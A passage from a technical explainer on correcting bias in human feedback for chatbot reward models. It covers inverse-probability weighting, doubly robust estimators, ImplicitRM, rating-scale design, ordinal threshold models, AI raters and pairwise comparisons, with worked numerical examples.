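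But requests interrupt people, so a developer can't send many. Recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their past ratings, have the same problem. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes unbiased ratings as costly and scarce. A small random sample is enough to test a reward model, but a developer who wants to train on millions of volunteered ratings has to correct them.

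### Weighting each rating

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. If a user had a 2% chance of giving feedback, the user's rating counts 50 times, once for the user and 49 times for similar users who stayed silent. Write $N$ for the number of users who saw the response, $s_j$ for the rating by user $j$ and $\hat p_j$ for the estimated feedback probability. The corrected mean is

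$$\hat s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\,\text{rated}}\frac{s_j}{\hat p_j}$$

If the estimates are right, each user appears with probability $p_j$ and then counts $1/p_j$ times, so each counts once on average. The developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying each rating's squared error by $1/\hat p_j$.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested weighting on a complete table of movie ratings. They revealed about 5% of the table, with probabilities that depended on the rating, and used that part to estimate the errors of two flawed prediction methods. One method predicted a 5 for many ratings that were actually 1, and the other predicted a 5 for the same number that were actually 4. The first method's true average error was 0.102 and the second's was 0.026. Without weights, the estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse method looked far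 better, because the revealed data contained so few 1s. With weights, both estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places. Schnabel and colleagues knew the right weights because they had set the probabilities themselves.

For response A, the correct weights are 50 for a 2, 100 for a 3, 50 for a 4 and 10 for a 5. Multiplying the 10, 30, 120 and 50 ratings received by these weights recovers the original 500, 3,000, 6,000 and 500 users. Now suppose the developer believes that users who would give a 5 have a 5% chance of giving feedback, when the chance is really 10%. Each 5 then gets a weight of 20, twice the correct weight.

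| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean if every user rated | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| Volunteered ratings, no weights | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| Correct weights | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| 5% assumed for top ratings | 3.71 | 3.81 |

One wrong probability brings back the wrong order. It harms B more because B has seven times as many users who would give a 5. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) states the general result for one such estimator, which is that the bias depends on the gap between the true and estimated probabilities.

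The last row uses a self-normalized version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ and so keeps the result between 1 and 5. With the wrong probability, the plain formula gives 3.90 for A and 5.15 for B. The mistake is obvious there because a mean of 5.15 is impossible on a five-point scale, but self-normalizing hides it.

Even with correct weights, a few ratings can dominate the result. B received only fifteen 3s, which stand for 1,500 users. The weighted difference between A and B has a standard error of about 0.09. Ratings from roughly 350 random users per response would give the same precision, whereas the weighted estimate needed 10,000 users to see each response. If the feedback probability is 0.1%, the average for Meta's hearts, one reaction stands for 1,000 messages.

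Developers can reduce the influence of such ratings by capping the weights or by pulling each estimated probability toward a common average. Both methods add some bias in exchange for stability. But *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes finding good probabilities as a major challenge.

### When the probability depends on the opinion

A developer can estimate feedback probabilities from data on each user and response, such as how often the user has rated before, the type of prompt and the length of the response. This is enough if users who look alike in the data are equally likely to give feedback whatever they think. Polarity self-selection violates that condition because the feedback probability depends on the opinion itself. The developer never sees the opinions of silent users, so it has to use something else in their place.

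The safest substitute is a random sample. Comparing its ratings with the volunteered ones gives the feedback probability for each score. With 400 randomly chosen users of response B, the share who would give a 5 is estimated at 35%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. Since 350 of 10,000 users volunteered a 5, the feedback probability for a 5 is between about 9% and 12%.

A developer who already has these 400 ratings doesn't need weights to judge B. The weights are useful for the many responses that nobody was asked about, but using them there assumes that people with the same opinion are equally likely to give feedback on all of these responses. Meta's findings show how this assumption can fail. A user may be just as happy with a clarifying question as with a final answer, yet give a thumbs-up only to the answer. It is therefore better to estimate the probability of feedback separately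 for the middle and the end of conversations, and for different uses.

Under the same assumption, the number of silent users also contains information. For every response, the weighted ratings should add up to the number of people who saw it:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{n_k}{p_k}=N$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of ratings received in category $k$. With the wrong 5% assumption, the sum is 10,500 for A and 13,500 for B, so the developer can see that there is an error. Each response gives one equation for the five unknown probabilities. Five responses with sufficiently different ratings would be enough in principle, but a developer would need many more in practice because of chance variation. If feedback probabilities also differ between responses for other reasons, the equations can have a neat solution that is wrong.

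If neither method is possible, the developer can at least check how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. With the other probabilities held fixed, A stays ahead of B as long as the assumed probability for a 5 is above about 6.1%. If the developer is confident that the true value is between 8% and 12%, A remains ahead. If it could be anywhere from 3% to 15%, the developer can't tell from the volunteered ratings which response is better.

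### Adding a prediction for silent users

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a model that predicts everyone's rating. The prediction for user $j$ is $\hat m_j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if the user gave a rating and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat s_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\hat m_j+\frac{o_j\,(s_j-\hat m_j)}{\hat p_j}\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted ratings of all users, then uses the ratings that arrived to correct the predictions. It is called doubly robust because either the predictions or the estimated probabilities that users give ratings can be wrong, as long as the other is right.

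For example, 10,000 users see a response, half of them new and half regular. New users would rate it 4.0 on average, and 10% of them submit a rating. Regular users would rate it 3.0 on average, and 2% of them submit a rating. Within each group, those who rate have the same opinions as those who don't. The true mean is 3.5, but the 600 submitted ratings average 3.83.

| Predicted ratings | Assumed feedback probabilities | Estimate |
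|---|---|---|
| Right (4.0 and 3.0) | Wrong (5% for both) | 3.50 |
| Wrong (3.8 for both) | Right (10% and 2%) | 3.50 |
| Wrong (3.8 for both) | Wrong (5% for both) | 3.84 |

This protection is much weaker when feedback depends on the opinion. Suppose the developer somehow has a model that predicts the true mean for every user, 3.65 for A and 3.40 for B, but again assumes a 5% response rate for top ratings. The doubly robust estimates are 3.72 for A and 3.96 for B, so B still wins. The predictions are right on average across all users but not for those who volunteer, and the correction term treats the volunteers' enthusiasm as an error in the predictions. A model that learns from volunteered ratings would usually do worse, because its predictions for silent users are already biased.

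*StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) shows that very small estimated probabilities can also make the bias and variance of both methods arbitrarily large. The paper's version limits this by self-normalizing the weights. It also fits the probabilities so that the weighted average of the predicted errors matches their average over all users. It remains doubly robust in large samples, but it still needs either the probabilities or the predicted errors to be accurate for every user-item pair.

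Researchers can check these methods on a few datasets of ratings that people didn't choose to give. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) uses three, including one in which users had to rate every test item. Developers can also use a small random sample to tune the correction. In methods such as AutoDebias, the developer trains on volunteered ratings with a set of weights, measures the error on the random sample, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats.

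The term "doubly robust" has another meaning in some work on language models. The method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) protects against a wrong preference model or a wrong estimate of the original AI model's probabilities. It doesn't deal with users who give no feedback.

### ImplicitRM

Much of what chatbot users do is less explicit than a rating. They copy a response, share it or move on. Copying suggests that they liked it, but not copying says little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning a reward model from such data. It assumes that a user copies a response only if the user both likes it and is willing to act:

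$$Y=Y^{*}\cdot T$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copies the response, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes it, and $T$ is 1 if the user is willing to act. The developer sees only $Y$. A user who copies a response must like it, but one who doesn't may be a passive user who likes it, an active user who dislikes it, or a passive user who dislikes it.

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the chance that a user likes the response, and the other estimates the chance that the user is willing to act. Suppose these are currently 60% and 30% for a response that nobody copied. A copy requires both, so its estimated chance was 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, and the chance of no copy was 82%. The chance that the user liked the response but was unwilling to act was 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The next training step therefore counts the response as 42/82, or 51%, liked and 49% disliked. The method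 updates both networks, recalculates these shares and repeats.

Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods on three datasets. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
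| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| StableDR | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The weighting methods did badly partly because they need explicit ratings, so to apply them to data on copying, Wang and colleagues had to count every uncopied response as disliked. ImplicitRM modestly outperformed the strongest competitors, which were designed for data in which only positive cases are labeled. It also did best when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train AI models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a safety test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competitor and 0.84 when uncopied responses were counted as disliked. Another AI model judged whether the responses were safe.

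The theory has a gap, however, because the developer can infer only the product of the two chances from the copies. A response that 60% of users like, with 30% willing to act, gets as many copies as one that 30% like, with 60% willing to act. Exchanging the two estimates leaves the training objective unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated shares of the groups are correct, but the developer doesn't know those shares. They also assume that liking and willingness to act are independent for a given prompt and response. More copies can't resolve the ambiguity, so the developer needs outside information, such as a random sample of users who say whether they liked the response.

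The experiments don't show whether the method overcomes this problem with real users, because the feedback was simulated. Wang and colleagues took existing labels, split them at the median into liked and disliked, and hid some of the liked ones. As they describe it, they chose which labels to hide at random, so every liked response was equally likely to be copied. In their own motivating example, however, people copy good factual answers but rarely copy good replies in casual conversation.

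Results got worse when they froze the network that estimates willingness to act, and they take this as evidence that willingness differs between responses. But freezing the network presumably left its estimates untrained, which could hurt results even if willingness were the same for every response. A better test would use real copying data from both factual questions and casual conversation, and ask a random sample of the same users which responses they liked.

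## Designing a rating scale and fitting its categories

A developer who gets a rating from every user still has to deal with scale effects. Some depend on the design of the scale, and others on the statistical model that turns categories into rewards. A good scale spreads ratings over several categories, gets similar ratings when people judge the same response again, and doesn't take too much of the raters' time.

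Most controlled experiments on rating scales come from survey research, where people describe their own mood, health or attitudes. In fewer experiments, people judge text, which is closer to the task of rating a chatbot.

### Number of points

A rating scale with more points can record finer differences, but only if raters can tell the points apart. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarizes a review by Cox, who concluded that two or three points provide too little information and that more than nine bring no benefit. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, reliability rises as the number of categories increases from two to about six, then stops rising.

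Part of that rise may be misleading, because a rater who likes the ends of a scale will pick them on every question, which makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. Chang compared four-point and six-point scales and found more of this personal style in the six-point answers. *QLiS*, which describes the development of a quality-of-life questionnaire, adds that Chang's six-point scale predicted an outside measure no better than the four-point scale.

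The right number of scale points also depends on the raters. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that people couldn't reliably distinguish some of the questionnaire's categories. It cites advice that seven points may suit people with strong verbal skills or practice with questionnaires, while five may suit the general public better. Following this advice, a developer could give trained raters a seven-point scale and ordinary users a five-point one.

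A longer scale may reduce crowding. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes a comparison in which answers on an 11-point scale were closer to a bell curve than answers on five or seven points. But it also describes an analysis of health questions in which four to six categories worked best, and longer scales usually fitted better after the analysts merged some categories. A longer scale can therefore produce a better-looking histogram without capturing more information. Comparisons between review platforms can't show whether a longer scale helps either.

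In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, moral choices and answers to open-ended questions. The students used the three scales in random order.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the 12 students' average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
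| Reliability of one student | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Reliability of the six women's average | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Reliability of the six men's average | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Agreement between students and models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The second row follows from the first. If the average of 12 raters has reliability $R$, the reliability of one rater is $R/(12-11R)$.

The 0–5 scale did best overall, with 0–100 close behind and 0–10 clearly worse. Scale length is unlikely to explain this, since both the shorter and the longer scale did better than 0–10. The dip in reliability also comes almost entirely from the six men, so one or two unusual raters could have caused it. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the 0–10 scale produced the most agreement between students and models. Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so they tested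 the range of the numbers and not the number of categories. The results are weak evidence for preferring 0–5 and no evidence that a wider range makes people more reliable.

### Labels, numbers and midpoints

The numbers on a scale can change the ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even with the same words at the ends. People seem to read a negative number as the opposite of a quality, and a low positive number as only its absence. In another experiment, numbering seven points from −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7 also moved answers toward the positive end. Ratings of AI responses already lean positive, so negative numbers would probably crowd them further toward the top of the scale.

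Labels can define what a 4 means, but they don't make the steps equal. A rater may see a bigger difference between "moderately negative" and "strongly negative" than between "slightly negative" and "moderately negative". *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* notes that it is hard to find suitable words for seven points. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines, advises developers to consider how complex the quality is and how well people read when choosing whether to label every point or only the ends. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that either kind of label makes ratings more reliable.

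In the threshold model, a more demanding top label should reduce crowding. In an earlier example, a better AI model raised the share of top scores from 31% to 69%. If the developer replaced "very good" with "I can't think of any improvement" and this raised the top threshold by as much as the responses had improved, the share would return to 31%. The old and new ratings would no longer be comparable, so the developer should have raters rescore some of the old responses with the new label.

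There is little evidence on midpoints. Cox preferred an odd number of points if a neutral position makes sense. *QLiS* points out that a midpoint gives undecided people a suitable answer but may tempt others to choose it. For a reward model, the main danger is that "average" and "I can't tell" end up in the same category. If a rater can't follow a proof and gives it a 3, the reward model learns to score the proof as mediocre. A separate "can't judge" button would avoid this.

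### Sliders and steps

Sliders did badly in early web experiments. Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) found that people using sliders took longer than people using ordinary buttons and were much more likely to quit, with an odds ratio of 6.9. If 1% of people quit a survey with buttons, about 6.5% would quit the same survey with sliders. People with less education had the most trouble. The sliders used Java, which some browsers handled badly, but Funke and colleagues concluded that this couldn't fully explain the difference.

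Newer results are more favorable. In *Slider versus Likert scales*, Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 406 people to a five-point scale or a 101-point slider and asked about their mood and feelings on their phones, up to four times a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference in reliability or validity between the two formats.

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested sliders for rating text. Crowd workers rated how positive or negative 100 Amazon reviews were, using a seven-point scale, a slider or a blank line on which they clicked. Each review received ten ratings in each format. Each format also had a version with separate scales for positive and negative feelings.

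| | Seven points | Slider | Click on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rating, single scale | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of one rating, two scales | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with the reviewer's stars, single scale | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Correlation with the reviewer's stars, two scales | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.879 |

The seven-point scale and the slider did equally well on these measures, and workers were fastest with the slider. The correlations use the average of ten ratings, which hides much of the error in a single rating. With only one rating per review, the slider came closest to a ranking that Han and colleagues built from comparisons.

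Clicking on a line is more precise than dragging a slider. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to mark percentages on a line from 0 to 100. The average error was 2.72 points for people who clicked and 3.66 for people who dragged. But the study disabled clicking on the sliders, which web sliders normally allow. The difference of about one point is also small next to the 12-point standard deviation of raters' personal averages in PRISM-X. Han and colleagues found clicking less reliable, so hand precision is probably not the limiting factor in ratings of text.

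The slider's starting position matters more, as in PRISM, where it made ratings of 50 ambiguous. Vollbracht and colleagues avoided this by showing no marker until people touched the line. Even without a starting marker, a slider may not spread ratings evenly. In *Documenting heritage language experience using questionnaires*, answers clustered at the start, middle and end of the sliders, although these sliders did show a marker in the middle.

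A developer can therefore use either format. A slider should have no starting position and should let raters click as well as drag.

### Separate scales for separate qualities

Splitting one quality into a positive and a negative scale seems to be a bad idea. In the *Baby Bear* experiment, it lowered the reliability of the seven-point scale and the slider, and workers took longer in all three formats.

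Separate scales for different qualities, such as correctness and coherence, are more useful because they can show when one quality has stopped distinguishing responses, as coherence nearly had in HelpSteer2. But a rater who likes a response may give it high scores on everything. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that scores for different qualities are less correlated when people judge each quality in a separate task. With five qualities, though, someone would have to read each response five times.

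A cheaper approach is to have different people score each quality on a small sample of responses. In HelpSteer2, for example, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. If the correlation stayed that high with separate raters, it would mostly reflect the responses themselves. If it fell a lot, even after allowing for disagreement between raters, the original raters were probably letting one judgment influence the other.

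### Rating responses alone or side by side

Someone who rates responses one at a time has to remember how they scored earlier ones to stay consistent. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how consistently people rate. Crowd workers rated 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They differed more often when the gap between them was longer.

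Best-worst scaling avoids this problem by showing several items together, usually four, and asking which is best and which is worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. An item's score is

$$\frac{\text{times chosen as best}-\text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

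A response that appears in eight sets and is best in five and worst in one gets a score of 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of judgments with both methods, counting one set of four as one judgment. They then split each method's judgments into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments. The advantage was largest for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

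But each best-worst judgment takes more work. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If that ratio applied here, making 30% as many judgments would take 1.35 times as long in total, with no saving. Chatbot responses are also much longer than the phrases in this experiment, and a rater would have to keep four of them in mind. Han and colleagues found that slider ratings ranked reviews similarly to repeated rounds of best-worst scaling, at a much lower cost, and they recommend the slider for large datasets.

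Best-worst scaling prevents crowding at the top because raters must pick a worst response in every set. But an excellent response can get a low score if it appears only with better ones, so the scores don't show whether any response is good enough. One way to keep information about both order and quality is to add magnitude estimates, which are numbers for how good each item is relative to a reference item. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that rankings worked best when people also gave these estimates.

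### Equal steps or learned thresholds

After collecting ratings, the developer has to decide what the categories mean. Squared error treats all steps between categories as equal, whereas an ordinal model uses only their order and learns the steps from the data. It assumes that a rater perceives a response as its reward $r$ plus some random noise, and gives a rating of at most $k$ if the sum is no higher than the threshold $\tau_k$. This gives

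$$P(\text{rating}\le k)=F(\tau_k-r)$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that the noise is at most $z$. The probability of a particular rating $k$ is the difference between two such terms, so the loss for one rating is

$$-\log\bigl[F(\tau_k-r)-F(\tau_{k-1}-r)\bigr]$$

The developer trains the thresholds together with the reward model. Adding the same number to every reward and every threshold doesn't change the predicted ratings, so the developer has to fix one threshold. The developer also has to fix the size of the rater noise. If its standard deviation is set to 1, a reward difference of 1 equals one standard deviation of the noise.

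Suppose the noise is normal and the four thresholds are −1.8, −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2. Three responses have latent values of 0, 1.5 and 3.0.

| Latent value | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top scores | 12% | 62% | 96% |
| Mean rating | 3.29 | 4.51 | 4.96 |

The responses are evenly spaced in latent value, but the mean rating rises by 1.22 from the first response to the second and by only 0.45 from the second to the third. A reward model that fits these means by squared error will make the gap between the two best responses much too small relative to the other gap, and changing $\beta$ can't correct this. An ordinal model with the right noise distribution recovers the equal gaps given enough ratings.

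The two losses also treat very good responses differently. If a response gets a 5, squared error penalizes a reward of 6 as much as a reward of 4. In the ordinal model, a top score means only that the response was above the top threshold, so a higher reward always fits that score at least as well.

One rating for each of the two best responses usually isn't enough to separate them, because both get the top score 60% of the time. The better one alone gets it 37% of the time, and the worse one alone gets it 2% of the time. With ten ratings each, the better response gets more top scores about 97% of the time.

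Developers rarely collect ten ratings per response, but a reward model can learn from many similar responses. If answers that explain their reasoning get the top score 96% of the time and other answers get it 62% of the time, the reward model can learn the difference even if each answer has only one rating.

An ordinal model can't correct every scale effect. If everyone gives a 3 where they would otherwise have given a 4, the model can learn that the 3 covers a wide range, but not which of those responses would have received a 4. The basic version also uses the same thresholds for all raters. If the ratings come only from people with strong opinions, the model will fit its thresholds and rewards to those people.

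### When nearly everyone gives the top score

More ratings can separate the responses at 1.5 and 3.0 because the noise sometimes pushes a rating below the top threshold, more often for the worse response. As responses improve, this happens too rarely to be useful. With the same thresholds, a response with a latent value of 4.5 misses the top score about once in 2,000 ratings, and one at 6.0 about once in 1.3 million, so after 100 ratings each, both will probably have only 5s.

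Those ratings are not enough to determine which response is better, whatever statistical model is used. The ordinal loss keeps falling as the reward rises, so the estimated reward depends on whatever limits it, such as a penalty on large values. The reward model may still give the two responses different rewards based on what it learned elsewhere, but we can't use their ratings to check whether that difference is correct.

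When all but a few ratings are in the top category, the estimated gap in quality between two responses depends heavily on the assumed noise. Suppose two responses get the top score 99% and 99.9% of the time. They are 0.76 standard deviations apart if the noise is normal, but 1.27 if it is logistic, which has slightly heavier tails. For shares of 62% and 96%, the two assumptions give nearly the same gap, 1.50 and 1.55. A developer whose ratings are mostly in the top category therefore needs new judgments, either on a scale with a more demanding top category or from comparisons.

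### The ordinal probabilistic reward model

There seem to be few published tests of learned thresholds in reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits such thresholds to graded comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a similarly named reward model, but it learns from comparisons without thresholds.

This ordinal probabilistic reward model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. To get these, it reads off how likely the underlying language model is to write each digit as its verdict. The chance that people prefer one response is the chance that its score is higher:

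$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_w(s)\sum_{t<s}p_l(t)$$

Here $p_w(s)$ is the probability that the preferred response has score $s$, and $p_l(t)$ is the probability that the other response has score $t$. For example, suppose the preferred response is equally likely to be a 7 or a 9, and the other is equally likely to be a 6 or an 8. A 9 always wins and a 7 wins half the time, so the preferred response has a 75% probability of scoring higher. Training raises this probability. The final reward is the average score, which is 8 for the preferred response and 7 for the other.

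Developers can also label responses as good, normal or bad, and train the reward model to score them 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. These labels set the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons alone don't determine.

The researchers trained versions with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 examples. The best one without quality labels averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the strongest of the older models in the comparison. Much of this difference could come from the underlying language model or the training data. A fairer test kept the same 32-billion-parameter language model and changed only the loss. Switching to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered performance by 1.1–2.1%.

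Quality labels had mixed effects. On the four benchmarks, they slightly lowered the average for three of the four model sizes and raised it for the largest. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which came mostly from AI with some manual correction. On role-play data with more careful human labels, the results were better:

| | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
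| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal probabilistic, no quality labels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal probabilistic, quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Without quality labels, the new model barely beat a Bradley-Terry model trained with a margin, a target minimum gap between the two rewards. Most of its advantage on this test therefore came from the labels.

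The labels also improved calibration. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the researchers didn't report this measure for a Bradley-Terry model, and they didn't train an AI model with the new rewards.

The method can also crowd scores together, because its loss pushes preferred responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, however small the difference between them. Using the average score preserves some distinctions that a single digit would lose. Taking only the most likely digit lowered performance by 8.7–17.5%, largely because so many responses tied.

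### AI raters

Replacing people with AI raters changes the scale effects but doesn't remove them. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 247 people and 23 models rated the harmfulness of the same stereotypes from 1 to 5, and the models gave a 5 about a third as often as the people did. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models' scores cluster on a few values away from the ends of the scale. In that paper's own study, GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' comments and predicted their 0–10 ratings. Its predictions averaged 1.2 points too high for fans who gave 0–2 and 0.8 points too low for those who gave 9 or 10. Some of this is normal caution when guessing from incomplete information. But when five models scored the same texts on 16 different scales, Jo and colleagues found that changing one feature, such as the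 number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high), which caution can't explain. Detailed scoring criteria didn't make the scores more stable, so a developer who uses AI raters should test at least one other scale before trusting the rewards.

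## Asking raters to compare responses

In a comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. There is no rating scale, so the developer has no categories to label and raters can't give many good responses the same top score. This removes several, but not all, of the distortions described so far.

### What cancels and what remains

In the earlier model, person $j$ places response $i$ on the scale at $b_j+a_jv_{ij}$, where $b_j$ is a personal offset, $a_j$ a personal stretch and $v_{ij}$ the latent value. Now add a term $c_{jx}$ for anything that affects all responses to prompt $x$ equally, such as this person's dislike of coding questions. The difference between two responses is

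$$(b_j+c_{jx}+a_jv_{1j})-(b_j+c_{jx}+a_jv_{2j})=a_j(v_{1j}-v_{2j})$$

When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the offset and the prompt term cancel. The stretch remains, but it is positive, so it can't change which response the rater prefers. A severe rater and a generous one with the same tastes will pick the same response. But because the offset and the prompt term cancel, a comparison can't show whether either response is good.

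Selection doesn't cancel. Suppose a share $g$ of users prefers response 1 and has a feedback probability of $p_1$, while those who prefer response 2 have a feedback probability of $p_2$. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward difference of

$$\log\frac{g}{1-g}+\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

The second term is the error from selection. If 60% of users slightly prefer response 1 and 40% strongly prefer response 2, and the second group is three times as likely to vote, response 2 gets 67% of the votes. This is a risk on arena websites, where visitors see responses from two unnamed models and choose whether to vote. Assigning raters to comparisons largely avoids it.

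The order of the responses can matter too. Suppose the response shown first gets a bonus of $h$, and the true reward difference is $d$. If the developer randomizes the order, the share of people who pick the better response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(d+h)+\sigma(d-h)\bigr]$$

With $d$ and $h$ both at 1, this share is 69% instead of 73%, and the fitted difference is 0.80 instead of 1. Randomizing the order therefore keeps the ranking correct but shrinks the fitted difference. A developer who records the order can estimate $h$ along with the rewards and remove its effect.

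Order effects can be very large when the rater is an AI model. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed three models 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs and Llama3-8B on 76%, although some of this inconsistency is random variation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order decided 8% to 84% of AI raters' choices, depending on the test, with a median of 40%.

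Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than the other. The Bradley-Terry model infers this from how consistently raters choose the same response, but raters can all agree on a small difference. If every rater slightly prefers the response without a typo, the votes are unanimous and the fitted gap becomes very large.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

If ratings and comparisons both measured quality well, they would usually favor the same response. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B. They recruited 26 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other 13 compared the pairs, with the option of calling the two responses equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. Four people judged each item,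 and the researchers combined three of the four judgments.

They then turned the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5, for example, was preferred to one rated 4. They did the same with GPT-3.5's judgments on about 42,000 pairs.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

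The two formats therefore disagreed on about 59% of the pairs when people judged them and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But about three quarters of the human disagreement came from pairs that were tied in one format and not in the other. The formats gave opposite winners for only 14% of all pairs. When both formats gave a winner, they matched 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

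When the two formats produced opposite winners, the responses were somewhat closer in quality, with ratings that differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the formats agreed. Bansal and colleagues also think that people look for different things in each format, and they asked some participants to explain their choices. In one example, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. People who rated the responses separately mostly checked whether they followed the rules. They gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second. One liked that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first boring.

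The experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement among people who all made comparisons, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement between one person and the combined verdict of three others was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the table gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. Changing both the format and the people lowered agreement no further than changing the people alone. This comparison probably understates the effect of the format, since combined judgments should be more stable than one person's, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain a large part of the 59%.

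In another test, raters saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7, the same scale used for the separate ratings. The preferences implied by the two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of pairs. Either seeing the responses side by side changes what people value, or the judgments are noisy.

### Later tests

People often contradict themselves even when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). As a rough benchmark, when people in the Bansal experiment preferred one response of a pair, that response was also rated higher only 40% of the time. The ratings were tied in another 40% of cases and higher for the other response in 20%.

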